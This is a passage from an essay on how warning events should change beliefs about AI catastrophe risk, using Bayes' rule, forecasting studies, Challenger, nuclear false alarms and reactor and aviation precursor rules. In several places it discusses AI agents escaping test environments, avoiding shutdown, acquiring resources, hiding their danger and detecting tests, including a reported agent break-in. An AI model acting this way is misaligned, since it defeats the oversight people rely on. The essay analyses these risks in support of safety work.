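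Suppose that restricting AI is justified once the probability of catastrophe passes 5%. The event then changes neither person's position, because the one who started at 10% already wanted restrictions and the one who started at 0.1% is still below the threshold. It changes the positions only of people whose priors were between about 0.26% and 5%. With a ratio of 2.5, that range shrinks to between 2.1% and 5%, and someone at 0.1% would need a ratio of about 53 to reach the threshold. A warning can therefore be very good evidence and still change few people's positions, if few have priors in the right range.

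Weak evidence can also add up. Ten incidents with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability someone gives the risk from 0.1% to about 5.5%, as long as each incident is separate evidence. Ten reports of the same fault in the same model count as closer to one incident than to ten.

Some researchers think probability is the wrong tool for describing AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. In its example, the evidence supports only a 1/6 degree of belief that a die will show a star, but as many as four of the six sides could have one, which would make the chance 4/6. CSET would record both numbers, which a branch of mathematics calls Belief and Plausibility.

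This is a fair objection to anyone who gives their prior to two decimal places, and it also applies to likelihood ratios, since nobody has data on how often dangerous AI gives warning. But a rough range can be enough. If the ratio is between 2 and 50, someone who starts at 0.1% should end up between 0.2% and 4.8%, which is entirely below the 5% threshold.

### Calling it a bug

A sceptic can most easily resist a warning by setting the likelihood ratio at 1, and calling an incident a bug often amounts to this. The sceptic says that complicated software misbehaves, so the agent had a 40% chance of copying itself out whether or not advanced AI is dangerous. Because the two probabilities are equal, neither one such incident nor a hundred would change the sceptic's odds that advanced AI is dangerous.

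The arithmetic is correct, and sometimes the ratio is close to 1. But whether it is close to 1 in a given case is an empirical question, and someone who thinks a safe world has a 40% chance of such an escape cannot also be surprised by one. If they put the chance at perhaps 2% a year earlier, they need a reason for the change that has nothing to do with the danger. They may have one, for example that the testers left a password in a file, which investigators can check. If sceptics write down their probabilities beforehand, it is much harder for them to decide afterwards that the event was to be expected.

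People who fear AI can make the opposite mistake. If they forget how often ordinary software does strange things, they underestimate how likely the event would be in a safe world, and so overestimate the ratio.

Two honest people can get different ratios because "the risk is real" covers several different predictions. Dangerous systems might be clumsy and give themselves away, or patient and wait. Suppose a visible incident has an 80% chance of happening if dangerous systems are clumsy, 5% if they are patient, and 4% if AI is safe. Someone who considers clumsy and patient systems equally likely, if AI is dangerous at all, gets a ratio of about 10.6. Someone who thinks dangerous systems would be patient nine times out of ten gets about 3.1. These two people could have the same prior for catastrophe and still disagree about how strong the incident is as evidence. So a doubter needs an opinion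 about what form the danger would take, even without believing in it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. The survey presents this unfamiliarity as a significant influence on how they judge the risk. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety.

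### What sceptics said would move them

A group of forecasters has tried to write such numbers down. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. This is the Tetlock study that the LessWrong post on convincing warning shots describes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results.

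Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two were domain experts. In an earlier tournament, all 11 had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

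Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could state the other's best arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI that spring, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

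The participants and researchers also suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds. For nearly all of them, it would be clear by 2030 whether they had happened. Participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of these events and about an hour each on forecasts for four. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would think catastrophe was if it happened.

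The LessWrong post is wrong about how the sceptics would respond to incidents that killed 100,000 people. Its figure of 0.25% comes from a question about a single AI disaster that causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. The question that mentions 100,000 deaths requires two disasters. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, must kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage.

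The table gives each group's median forecast if the event happens. The ratios are worked out from the sceptics' starting point of 0.10%.

| Event | Time spent on the forecast | Sceptics' probability of catastrophe | Implied ratio | Concerned group's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI disaster | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 2.5 | 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 3.2 | 37% |
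| Two AI disasters, the second larger | 1 hour | 1.30% | 13 | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1 hour | 1.00% | 10 | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 10 minutes | 1.00% | 10 | 28% |

After an hour's thought, the sceptics treated two growing disasters as about four times stronger evidence than their quick forecasts had implied. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that such a sequence would prove the sceptics wrong on two counts, because they had expected AI to do little harm by 2030 and society to respond well to early signs of harm. On the revised figure, the laboratory finding is about as informative as the disasters, rather than more informative, as it was on the LessWrong post's figures.

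The ratios are rough because they come from the medians of very small groups, and medians can combine into beliefs that no single person could hold. A person's starting probability has to lie between their probability if the event happens and their probability if it doesn't. In a ten-minute version of the question about evaluators, the sceptics' starting median was 0.10%, which is lower than both their median if the event happened (0.25%) and their median if it didn't (0.15%).

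A forecast of catastrophe also depends on both what an event reveals about the danger and how people respond to the event, which the simple Bayes' rule example keeps separate. After an hour's thought, the concerned group would be *less* worried if AI killed 100,000 people, presumably because they expected governments to respond. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expect warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of the world's population, and others don't.

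In the last row of the table, the most informative event before 2030 for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably sensible, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they may have learned something you haven't. But a change of mind has the same drawback as Kokotajlo's threshold, since someone has to respond to the original evidence first.

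One rejected candidate is an example of a ratio near 1. Participants considered the possibility that, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate that AI models develop goals such as acquiring resources, which would be useful for almost any other aim. The median probability was 65% among the concerned participants and 14% among the sceptics, but the median member of each group said such papers would not affect their forecast at all. One concerned participant thought the behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate, and a sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed it.

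Rosenberg and colleagues raise as a limitation that the sceptics may also have been picturing milder events than the concerned group. People who agree on the definition of a warning shot can still forecast different events. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, for example, a worried person might imagine it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might imagine something that meets the wording only on a technicality. One sceptic made this point about the evaluators' finding, noting that the three abilities might be only barely present and that the question did not require the AI to harm anyone.

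Finally, sceptics who give low probabilities may still support action. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If their threshold for action is 1% instead of 5%, someone at 0.1% needs a ratio of about 10 to reach it, and three of the events in the table would be enough.

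### Later surveys

More recent research gives little reason to expect argument alone to resolve the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier tournament from which the sceptics came. Specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The 2023 study has since appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

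Superforecasters do change their forecasts on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts of how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. These forecasts concern AI's importance rather than its danger, so the increase is not the change of mind in the table. Someone could expect AI to matter as much as electricity and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

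None of this measures the effect of an actual incident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) questioned an audience before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, so it tests how people respond to arguments. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, came close to a natural experiment by accident. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* announced the results as a baseline and predicts that the incidents would have influenced the answers. Measuring that influence would require surveying the same people again.

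### Why near misses divide people

Most candidates for a warning shot will be near misses, which are easier to overlook than a disaster that kills 100,000 people. A near miss is evidence for the risk, because something went wrong, but also evidence against it, because it didn't end in disaster.

Suppose that in a dangerous world an AI agent breaks out of its test environment in 40% of years, and 25% of breakouts end in disaster. In a safe world it breaks out in 4% of years, and 1% of breakouts end in disaster. In both worlds, engineers contain the rest. The chance of a contained breakout in a given year is then 30% in the dangerous world and about 4% in the safe one. Because a contained breakout is about 7.6 times as likely in the dangerous world, it is a fairly strong warning.

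Someone who already assumed that agents break out in 40% of years in either world learns only that the latest breakout ended well. A breakout has a 75% chance of ending well in the dangerous world and a 99% chance in the safe one, so the ratio is 0.76 and the near miss is mildly reassuring. The same report frightens the other person, but neither has made an error. They started with different beliefs about how common breakouts are.

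People also make real errors in judging near misses. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it escaped failure only by luck. Those who read about the lucky escape rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the success, and much more highly than those who read about the failure.

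In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), written with Matthew Cronin, they asked people to imagine living in a place at risk of flooding, and told some of them that earlier storms had passed without damage through good luck. Those people were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they were members of the general public or had a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants varying probabilities of damage from a hurricane and asked them to decide whether to evacuate. Past luck still made people less cautious, though it should have made little difference because they had already been given the odds for that storm.

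The effect of a near miss depends on how it is presented. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin compared near misses that looked like disasters that did not occur with ones that looked like disasters that almost happened. People took more risks after the first kind, while the second cancelled that effect and encouraged them to protect themselves. They found this pattern with hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

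Participants made these decisions about imaginary storms and ships, and had nothing to lose. But their decisions suggest why it matters how an AI company describes an incident. A company could truthfully describe the same incident as "our safeguards contained the agent" or "one more unpatched server and the agent would have escaped". Readers of the second description would probably want more done, although they would have no more evidence than readers of the first.

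### Challenger

The best-known case of people growing used to near misses is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found an eroded O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that each time engineers found O-ring erosion, they studied it, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. The next damaged ring then looked normal if it was not much worse than what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the phrase Gwern applies to the patches on Sydney.

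The O-rings in the space shuttle's booster joints were not designed to erode, so the first erosion was strong evidence that the engineers did not understand the joint. After several flights they expected erosion, and each safe return looked like evidence of a safety margin. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this reasoning because the designers had never meant the rings to erode. He saw erosion as a clue that something was wrong and thought nobody could infer safety from it.

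The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold would stiffen the rings. The discussion covered flights with ring damage, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather with no obvious pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage, which provided much of the evidence because they showed how rare damage was in warm weather. Rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Challenger launched in far colder weather than any of these flights.

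Vaughan warns against concluding that the engineers should have seen the Challenger disaster coming. The signs that look clear now reached them one at a time over several years, mixed with reassuring ones, and some were weak or had become routine. People investigating an AI incident are likely to see similarly scattered and ambiguous signs. Whether they can tell if the incident is part of a pattern may depend on how many uneventful runs people recorded.

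### The Cold War's false alarms

Experts read the record of Cold War nuclear near misses in two ways. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles.

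One reading of past nuclear incidents is that the world was lucky. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report for the think tank Chatham House by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, examines 13 cases of near nuclear use and stresses how often the outcome depended on an individual's judgement. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested an optimistic and a pessimistic theory of complex organisations against the history of American nuclear weapons, and found that the pessimistic one fitted better. The other reading is that the safeguards worked. Bruno Tertrais, in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), argues that most of these incidents were not nearly as close to war as people say. On this reading, Petrov was one of the safeguards, because his job was to assess alarms and he assessed one correctly.

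The absence of nuclear war is some evidence for the optimists. If each of 13 incidents had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was about 25%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 88%. The peaceful outcome favours the lower estimate by about 3.5 to 1, which should move an open-minded person a little but is far from settling the matter. The absence of war is not evidence about how often false alarms happen. Someone who had thought they were almost impossible should have become more worried after the 1979 false alarm, even though no war followed.

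Both sides in the nuclear argument know what a nuclear war is and how a false alarm could start one, so they disagree only about how close the alarm came to doing so. After a contained AI breakout, people also disagree about whether such an event could lead to catastrophe at all.

### When no warning comes

If a warning would be evidence for the risk, the absence of a warning must be evidence against it. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a person's current probability for the risk must be the average of the probabilities they would hold with and without a warning, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Someone who would become more worried after an incident but no less worried after many years without one has made a mistake.

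The more strongly the risk predicts a warning, the more the absence of one should lower belief in the risk. In the earlier example, a visible incident has an 80% chance of happening if dangerous systems are clumsy and a 4% chance if AI is safe. Someone who initially puts the risk at 10%, and assumes any dangerous systems would be clumsy, should lower that to about 2.3% if no incident happens. This is the strong form of the case for waiting, and it is a good argument for anyone who accepts the 80% figure.

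If the clumsy systems are replaced with patient ones, which have only a 5% chance of giving themselves away, the same silence lowers the 10% only to 9.9%. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to avoid detection, and Kokotajlo sees only a narrow range between harmless and unstoppable systems. Both views are reasons to take this possibility seriously. If either is right, a quiet period is almost as probable in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

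Most people are unsure which kind of danger to expect. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of dangerous systems, and thinks they are equally likely to be clumsy or patient, should lower that probability to about 6% if no warning comes. But if the systems are dangerous, the probability that they are the patient kind has risen from 50% to about 83%. After a long quiet period, people who take the risk seriously should therefore worry less overall but more about deception.

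Possible concealment can make the absence of a warning less reassuring, but it cannot turn that absence into evidence of danger. Belief in the risk would be impossible to disprove, as a sceptic may suspect, if every missing warning counted as a sign of concealment and raised the probability of danger. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 study did not reason this way. Their median risk estimate would fall from 25% to 22.78% if evaluators found no ability to replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown by the end of 2030. That drop is small, but they had given evaluators only a 25% chance of finding the ability.

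The same question shows that the absence of a warning can bring people closer together than a warning would. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, and this question was the best at narrowing the disagreement for 49 of the 121 pairs. In the median pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If evaluators made the finding, the gap would widen to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would change their estimate much more. If evaluators did not make the finding, the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

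A year without incidents is also weak evidence of safety unless someone would have noticed and reported any that occurred, just as a negative medical test is reassuring only if the test usually detects the disease. Researchers can make problems easier to find by trying to provoke bad behaviour under controlled conditions, though this helps less if a system can detect that it is being tested.

Before deciding to wait for a warning, a doubter should estimate how likely a visible one would be if the danger were real. If the probability is 80%, a long quiet period would justify much of their confidence. If it is 5%, they are waiting for something that probably wouldn't happen even if they were wrong. Many doubters also find near misses reassuring. They can consistently be reassured by both quiet years and contained incidents only if an actual disaster would alarm them, which leaves the disaster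 as their only warning.

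## How nuclear power, aviation and public health define a warning event

Nuclear power, aviation and public health each have an official definition of an event short of a disaster that someone must report or investigate. All three definitions mention the harm that the event is meant to warn of, so none has definitional independence. Officials still apply them routinely, without first having to agree on how dangerous reactors, aeroplanes or viruses are.

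### Scoring a reactor fault

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because material in the fuel is still decaying. If the cooling fails, the fuel can overheat and melt, which engineers call core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, runs an Accident Sequence Precursor programme to work out how close each mishap came to core damage.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the thresholds. For events that could start an accident, such as a sudden shutdown or the loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that the event has happened. When equipment was broken or out of service for a while but nothing happened that required it, they calculate how much that condition raised the probability of core damage while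 it lasted.

An event generally counts as a precursor if the calculated probability of core damage is at least one in a million. At one in 10,000 it is an important precursor, and at one in 1,000 it is a significant one, which the NRC reports to Congress. Since 1988, a higher threshold for sudden shutdowns at some plants has kept uneventful shutdowns from being counted as precursors.

The wording openly presupposes a risk. NRC (1999) says the programme looks for sequences that could have caused severe core damage "if additional failures had occurred". Somebody has to decide which additional failures to consider and how likely each one was. The work goes like this:

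1. The company running the plant sends the NRC an event report, as federal rules require.
2. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory compare the report with a checklist, which includes the loss of grid power and the failure of an emergency generator. They also keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports drop out here.
3. An NRC analyst makes a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions. This is often enough to show that the event was not a precursor.
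4. For the remaining events, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant and changes it to match what failed. Everything that did not fail keeps its usual chance of failing.
5. The analyst calculates a first score as if the crew could repair nothing, then considers what they could realistically have done.
6. A second analyst and a manager check the result. If the event is a precursor, the company has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

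Step 4 largely determines the result. Suppose a plant has lost grid power and depends on two emergency generators, each of which fails to start three times in 100. Ignoring faults that would disable both, the chance of losing all power is about one in 1,100. If one generator was already out of service for maintenance, the chance is three in 100. The plant kept power in both cases, but a total loss of power was about 33 times more likely in the second.

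The fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama has one of the highest scores. On 22 March 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks around a wall seal set fire to the cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The operators cooled the reactor with pumps intended for other jobs, and the core was not damaged. NRC analysts later scored the fire at 4×10⁻¹, meaning they would expect those failures to lead to core damage about four times in ten.

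Most precursors are much less dramatic than this. One NRC annual report counts 138 of them in a decade. The NRC doesn't have to decide whether any one precursor is *the* warning about nuclear power, because it measures the small amount of danger in each.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The NRC set up the programme too late to help foresee the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It began in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Eighteen months before the accident, a very similar event had happened at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors.

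According to an NRC staff account that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) sent to Congress, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was running at about 9% of full power on the evening of 24 September 1977 when a false signal interrupted the supply of water that carried heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. Someone had left a relay out of the valve's control circuit. The valve opened and closed about nine times and then stuck open.

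The reactor was losing cooling water, but the operators' gauge showed the level rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system had pushed water into the tank where the level was measured. The emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators turned them off after about three minutes. After about 20 minutes, they realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed another valve to stop the leak. The only damage was to some metal insulation and an air duct, which was dented.

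At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, the relief valve stuck open again. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100 because they feared filling the system completely. They took 138 minutes to find the leak. By then much of the core had been out of the water, and it was badly damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

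At least three people had foreseen this. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that core damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if Davis-Besse had been at full power. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed how the water level could rise while pressure fell. The authority sent his report on very small leaks to Babcock & Wilcox, and the company's project manager, James McFarland, replied with its comments.

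The engineers knew how water, steam and hot fuel behave, so they could ask what the same leak would do in a reactor producing more heat. They did not need a model of how often reactors melt down to do this. The Davis-Besse core was almost new and had run for the equivalent of only one day at full power, so it had far less heat to remove. The engineers recognised that the operators had been lucky with the timing, as operators are in any near miss.

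Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told other plants what operators should do. Bert Dunn, who wrote the memo, wanted Babcock & Wilcox to tell its customers to keep the pumps running. Colleagues in another department worried that this could overfill the system. They asked for a ruling but still didn't have one when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The President's Commission on the accident found a serious lack of communication within and among the companies involved, and a similar problem at the NRC.

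So the crew at Three Mile Island repeated the Davis-Besse crew's mistake. Mike Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the night of that mistake, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

### What the risk model could have shown

The NRC already had a model of how often reactors would melt down, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400. Congressman Morris Udall asked the Advisory Committee how likely the Davis-Besse event would have seemed beforehand to an analyst using the study, and three of the committee's fellows tried to find out.

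WASH-1400 used event trees, which start with a fault and branch at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its outcome. When the fellows traced Davis-Besse through the original trees, they arrived at an outcome in which the core did not melt. WASH-1400's analysts had dropped that path from their list of main risks.

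The trees described a different kind of plant. WASH-1400's analysts had drawn them for a Westinghouse reactor, whereas in Babcock & Wilcox reactors of the time, losing the main water supply opened the relief valve even if the backup supply was working. The trees therefore missed the chance that the valve would open and then stick. The fellows drew a new tree and estimated how often an event like Davis-Besse should happen:

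3 losses of feedwater a year × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.027 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0012 a year

The 0.5 is there because plants had blocked the relief valve about half the time. The 0.03 is the chance that the valve sticks open, the 0.027 is the chance that the operators turn off the emergency pumps, and the 0.999 is the chance that they then find the leak in time. This gives one such event in about 800 years of operation at a single reactor. For Three Mile Island the last factor is 0.125, the chance that the operators miss the leak, which gives about one in 6,600 reactor-years. The fellows concluded that anyone could have made these estimates before either event, because the data and the method already existed and only the right tree was missing.

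The weakest number is 0.027, which is 0.3 cubed, the probability that three people in the control room would all make the mistake if each had an independent 0.3 chance of making it. But they had learned the same procedure, and the fellows admitted that the procedure may have been at fault. If training made the mistake nearly certain, the Three Mile Island estimate rises to about one in 180 reactor-years. Representatives of Électricité de France, the French power company, similarly got a probability of about three in ten million for the accident with WASH-1400's methods, but as much as six in 1,000 when they linked the failures through operator errors.

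American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years. The Commission thought that, on WASH-1400's own figures, the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island in that time. There is good reason to distrust any single number here, but each one can be disputed. It was also possible to say in 1977 that the operators' training mattered more than the valve.

The NRC eventually gave Davis-Besse a score of 10⁻³, just high enough to count as a significant precursor. A different accident in March 1978 at Rancho Seco, a Californian plant by the same builder, scored 3×10⁻¹, 300 times higher. Davis-Besse was running at very low power during its event, which probably explains some of the gap. Its score measures how close that reactor came to core damage, but the event was important because of what the same mistake would do at another reactor. An event can therefore carry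 a very important warning even if its precursor score is low.

### Aviation's serious incidents

Aviation investigators use a similar idea, without the arithmetic. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules in Annex 13 to the treaty on international flight. The current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), took effect on 28 November 2024.

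Annex 13 defines an accident by outcomes that people can check, such as someone being killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft suffering major damage or going missing. Britain's *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident* specifies which injuries count, such as one that puts a person in hospital for more than 48 hours. A serious incident involves "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". *30 years of investigating serious incidents*, by Britain's air accident investigator, the AAIB, quotes the rule that a serious incident differs from an accident "only in the result".

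"High probability" presupposes a judgement about risk, and Annex 13 gives no numerical threshold for it. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's accident investigators, the BAAI, instead refers to an accident that "nearly occurred". Hong Kong's AAIA has a procedure for making the judgement, in which investigators ask whether the incident could believably have become an accident and how effective the remaining defences would have been. If few or no defences remained, the probability may have been high. This is step 4 of the NRC's method, using judgement instead of calculation.

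An attachment to Annex 13 also lists typical examples, such as a near collision in which a pilot had to swerve, or fuel running so low that the crew declared an emergency. In July 2017 an Air Canada airliner approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway on which four other airliners were waiting. It descended to about 60 feet above the ground before climbing away. Nobody was hurt, but it was clear without any theory of aviation that the plane would have hit the waiting airliners within seconds if it had kept descending.

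How less obvious cases are classified depends on who is judging. According to an Asia-Pacific working paper published by ICAO, each country in practice decides for itself, so some serious incidents may not be investigated. The country where a serious incident happens must investigate it if the aircraft's maximum mass is above 2,250 kg. The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent future accidents, and Annex 13 expressly excludes apportioning blame. Under the definitions in the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft accident and incidents*, even a finding about what caused an incident does not imply that anyone was at fault.

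The rule against blame makes the label easier to accept. An airline can agree that it had a serious incident without conceding that it was careless or that flying is too dangerous. An AI company that agrees it has had a warning shot concedes much more, because most people who use the phrase also think the company should slow down.

### Reporting a disease nobody has identified

Nuclear engineers and air investigators know which accident they are trying to prevent, but health officials often have to act before they know what is making people ill. Before 2005, the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, which spread between continents in 2003, was not on the list because it was new.

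Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005. Annex 2 now contains a flowchart, called the decision instrument, for national health officials. A few diseases go straight to the World Health Organization (WHO): smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the duty applies however few cases there are. For other events that might concern other countries, including those with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

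- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

The terms "serious" and "significant risk" in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations assume only that diseases can kill people and cross borders, which nobody involved disputes. Annex 2 also gives examples that officials can check, such as an unusually large number of cases for the place and season, or illness among health workers. An unknown cause is a reason to call an event unusual and so favours reporting it, whereas doubters in the AI debate tend to treat such ignorance as a reason to wait.

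One of the examples under the fourth question is whether foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. This part of the instrument depends on how people respond, as does Kokotajlo's definition of a warning shot. That does little harm here, because trade restrictions do result from what other people fear and because a yes to this question alone is not enough.

Notifying WHO is a separate step from declaring a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an "extraordinary event" that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General decides whether to declare one after advice from a committee of experts, and people have criticised these decisions from both sides.

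WHO declared an emergency over H1N1 swine flu on 25 April 2009 and a pandemic on 11 June. The disease was mild for most people, and laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO and national authorities of exaggerating the danger. Critics also noticed that in May 2009 WHO had removed the words "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website, and they suspected it had changed the definition to fit the event. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues later estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2012) that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year.

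Critics made the opposite complaint about WHO's response to Ebola in West Africa. WHO announced Guinea's outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The death toll eventually passed 11,000. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent group that WHO commissioned, called the delay unjustifiable. It recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that the Director-General could raise an alarm without declaring a full emergency.

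In both episodes, early reporting worked reasonably well, and the dispute was about the declaration. Four questions were enough to decide that an outbreak deserved attention, but not how much disruption it justified. Critics judged how much was justified partly by how many people died afterwards.

### Depending on a risk model without circularity

| Field | Threshold | Who applies it | Words that presuppose a risk | What a doubter has to accept |
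|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Usually a one in a million chance or more of core damage, given the event | NRC analysts | "Core damage", "if additional failures had occurred" | A numerical model of the plant |
| Aviation | A "high probability of an accident" | Investigators in each country | "High probability" | A believable path to a crash |
| Public health | Two yeses out of four | National health officials | "Serious", "significant risk" | That diseases spread across borders |

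Gwern's argument should apply most strongly to the NRC's definition, since a faulty generator counts as a warning only given a theory of how reactors melt down. The definition avoids circularity because analysts built that theory from parts they could test without waiting for a meltdown.

Operating data could show that WASH-1400's assumptions were wrong, which would not have been possible if its model were circular. WASH-1400 assumed that a reactor would lose its main water supply three times a year, and Babcock & Wilcox reactors did so three times each on average in the 12 months before Three Mile Island. Other assumptions did not match the data. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that pumps driven by steam turbines generally failed 10 to 100 times as often as WASH-1400 had assumed. NRC staff thought the newer failure data might roughly triple their best estimate of the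 chance of a meltdown.

Someone who thinks a meltdown is almost impossible can therefore dispute the NRC's score for an event, but they have to say which branch of the tree is wrong. Records from other plants will often show whether they are right. According to an older NRC report, the agency also uses precursors as "a partial check" on the accidents its models predict. This could become circular if analysts treated a high score as proof that the model was correct, because the score is the model's own output. The evidence about the model is the event itself, in this case the stuck valve.

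This was possible without a record of past catastrophes. When WASH-1400 came out, American power companies had never had a meltdown in this type of reactor, but they had thousands of valves, pumps and generators, and statistics on how often each one failed. They also knew how an accident could damage the core, since everyone agreed that uncovered fuel overheats. Knowing this mechanism was enough for Dunn and Michelson, even without the statistics.

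The third was an *authority* whose scores people on different sides would use. The law requires companies to submit their reports, and in 1998 the commissioners insisted that the people who study events stay independent of those who license plants. Anyone can search the results in the database on the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. This authority did not depend on everyone trusting the model. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found that WASH-1400 had greatly understated its uncertainty, but the group also recommended analysing precursors as they appeared, a recommendation that became the programme.

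### Which of these AI has

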